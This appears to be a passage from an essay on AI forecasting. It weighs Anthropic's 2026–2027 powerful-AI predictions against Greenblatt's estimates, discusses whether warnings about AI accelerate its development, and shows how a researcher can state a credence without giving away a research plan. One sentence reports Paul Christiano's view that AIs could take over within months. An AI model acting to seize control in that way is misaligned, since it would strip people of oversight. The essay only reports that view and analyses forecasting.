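| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or might take much longer | A serious possibility |
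| Anthropic's blog post, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Over 50% |
| Anthropic's advice to the White House, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps 25% or more |
| The same advice | "will be built during this Administration" | Perhaps 80% by January 2029 |

The blog post also cited Amodei's essay as the source of the forecast, although the essay made a much weaker statement. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He put the chance at around 6%, mainly because the forecast would require progress far above existing trends. He gave the company credit for making a forecast at all, but wished it had added predictions for the intervening months.

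How much anyone can learn from the outcome depends on the difference between "expect" and "could". If Anthropic meant a 50% chance and powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the outcome favours Greenblatt's forecast by 94 to 50, or less than two to one. If it does arrive, the outcome favours Anthropic's forecast by 50 to 6, or more than eight to one. If Anthropic meant only 25%, a miss would favour Greenblatt's forecast by just 94 to 75, and the company could reasonably say it had hardly been wrong.

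To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt proposed counting it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AIs clearly can't do essentially all AI research, most remote scientific work and most remote office jobs. He estimated that for the forecast to come true, engineers at AI companies would have to be working almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AIs would have to take over nearly all of their engineering by December. He himself expected a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of the year.

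It is early December, so the "late 2026" part of the forecast period is almost over, though Greenblatt's deadline is still seven months away. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research and development in August and doing none of it fully autonomously, which is far from automating all engineering by December. But Greenblatt thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about 70%, and Lifland and colleagues infer a speed-up of that size at Anthropic from METR's report. Either the engineers are much faster than anyone has reported or, more likely, Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would help with other work.

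Greenblatt said he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15% if AIs were speeding up engineers about threefold by June. Given the new forecasts from the AI 2027 group, a chance of at least 15% now seems reasonable, though still well below 50%. Anthropic's forecast will probably prove too early, but by a year or two rather than a decade.

Anthropic's leaders have since become more careful about dates. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to capabilities, hold for "a year or two longer". That moves the date to between mid-2027 and mid-2028 and adds a condition. The same month, Anthropic wrote that AI able to build its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", a claim that can't be proved wrong because it gives no date or probability.

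In September Amodei said he expected AI capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, as Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. The forecast has a date, but people will disagree about whether it came true. Listeners who want to plan would learn more if he named one specific task that AI can't do now and that he expects it to do by then.

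### Whether warnings speed AI up

Warning people that AGI could be dangerous involves telling them that it could be extremely powerful, and some of them will decide to build it. On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has warned about AI longer than almost anyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

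Altman had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, who had publicly criticised him two months earlier. But Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he should know why it exists, and other accounts support part of the story. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes Yudkowsky's strong influence on Thiel's early AI investments and on one of DeepMind's founders.

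Hagey also points out that Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Some of his influence may have come from that enthusiasm, or from introducing people to each other. The founders of DeepMind might have found another investor within a year. The claim that he did "more than anyone else" is hard to believe if that includes the inventors of the transformer, who would have needed no encouragement from him.

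The effect on safety is also unclear. One commenter thought the world was better off with OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead than with whoever would otherwise have built AGI, such as a financial firm or a big company with no interest in the risks. That might be true even if both companies brought AGI closer, but the view has become harder to defend as the two companies have competed harder.

A warning could be harmless in the typical case but harmful on average, as an invented example shows. Suppose a widely read essay leads 100 people to join a field of 100,000 who work on capabilities, and 50 to join a field of 2,000 who work on safety. Capabilities research grows by 0.1%, which over five years brings transformative AI forward by less than two days, while safety research grows by 2.5%. In the typical case, that seems a good trade. But if there's also a 1% chance that one of the readers founds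 a company that brings transformative AI forward by a year, that chance adds 3.65 days to the expected acceleration. As with research papers, most of the expected acceleration may come from a rare case that nobody can identify in advance.

Such a founder would probably make less difference now than in 2010. AGI was an obscure idea then, and a warning could be the first serious argument for it that an investor had heard. Today investors can try the products for themselves, and so can governments. Amodei says policymakers used to be hard to convince because AI looked like just another consumer technology, and he credits the change mainly to what recent models can do, especially Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws. If he's right, warnings now add less to the money going into AI, and perhaps also less to the pressure for regulation.

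A company's warning about its AI can also, awkwardly, encourage investors. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic treats the threshold as a sign of danger, but an investor may read the same sentence as a sign that the company's products are about to improve very quickly. Anthropic was right to disclose this, but nobody has measured which reading has had more effect.

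What people ask for probably matters more than how alarming they sound. Warnings that China will control the future if it builds AGI first are an argument for spending more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Anyone who takes both the forecast and the request seriously has little reason to start an AI laboratory. But some people will believe the forecast and ignore the request, which is roughly what Altman's story about Yudkowsky describes.

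A warning about a particular approach is riskier than a general one, because it shows developers where to look. Steven Byrnes can say that brain-like AI would be hard to make safe, and this won't add much to its appeal, since neuroscientists and several companies are already interested in it. But if he said which part of the brain's learning method researchers were about to figure out, he would be giving them a research plan.

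### One credence in three versions

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance that brain-like AI will produce transformative AI by the end of 2031. Part of her reason is a small experiment that worked surprisingly well after she changed how her system stores memories. She could say any of the following:

| What she says | What listeners learn about the date | What developers learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Brain-like AI could transform the world within five years." | Very little, since "could" fits 1% as well as 60% | Somebody takes the approach seriously |
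| "I give it a 10% chance by the end of 2031 if nobody slows it down. Without one result I'd rather not describe, I'd say 4%." | Her credence, its condition, and how much depends on the secret | She has found something |
| "I give it 10%, because changing the memory system in this way made it learn from far fewer examples." | Enough for experts to check her reasoning | What to build |

Listeners can use the second version to update their own estimates. Going from 4% to 10% means that the hidden result multiplied her odds by about 2.7. Someone who started at 2% and fully trusts her judgement of the experiment can multiply their own odds by the same factor and get about 5%. They don't need to adopt her 10%, which also reflects everything else she believes about the brain.

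Only the third version lets anyone discover that her experiment had a bug. She could get some of that benefit by showing the details to two or three people she trusts and telling the public whether they agreed.

The second version may still reveal too much if she has published only on memory, because rivals will guess where to look. In that case she can leave out the sentence about the secret result and give just the 10%, the date and the condition. Her listeners will know what she believes, but they'll have to guess whether it comes from a discovery or a hunch.
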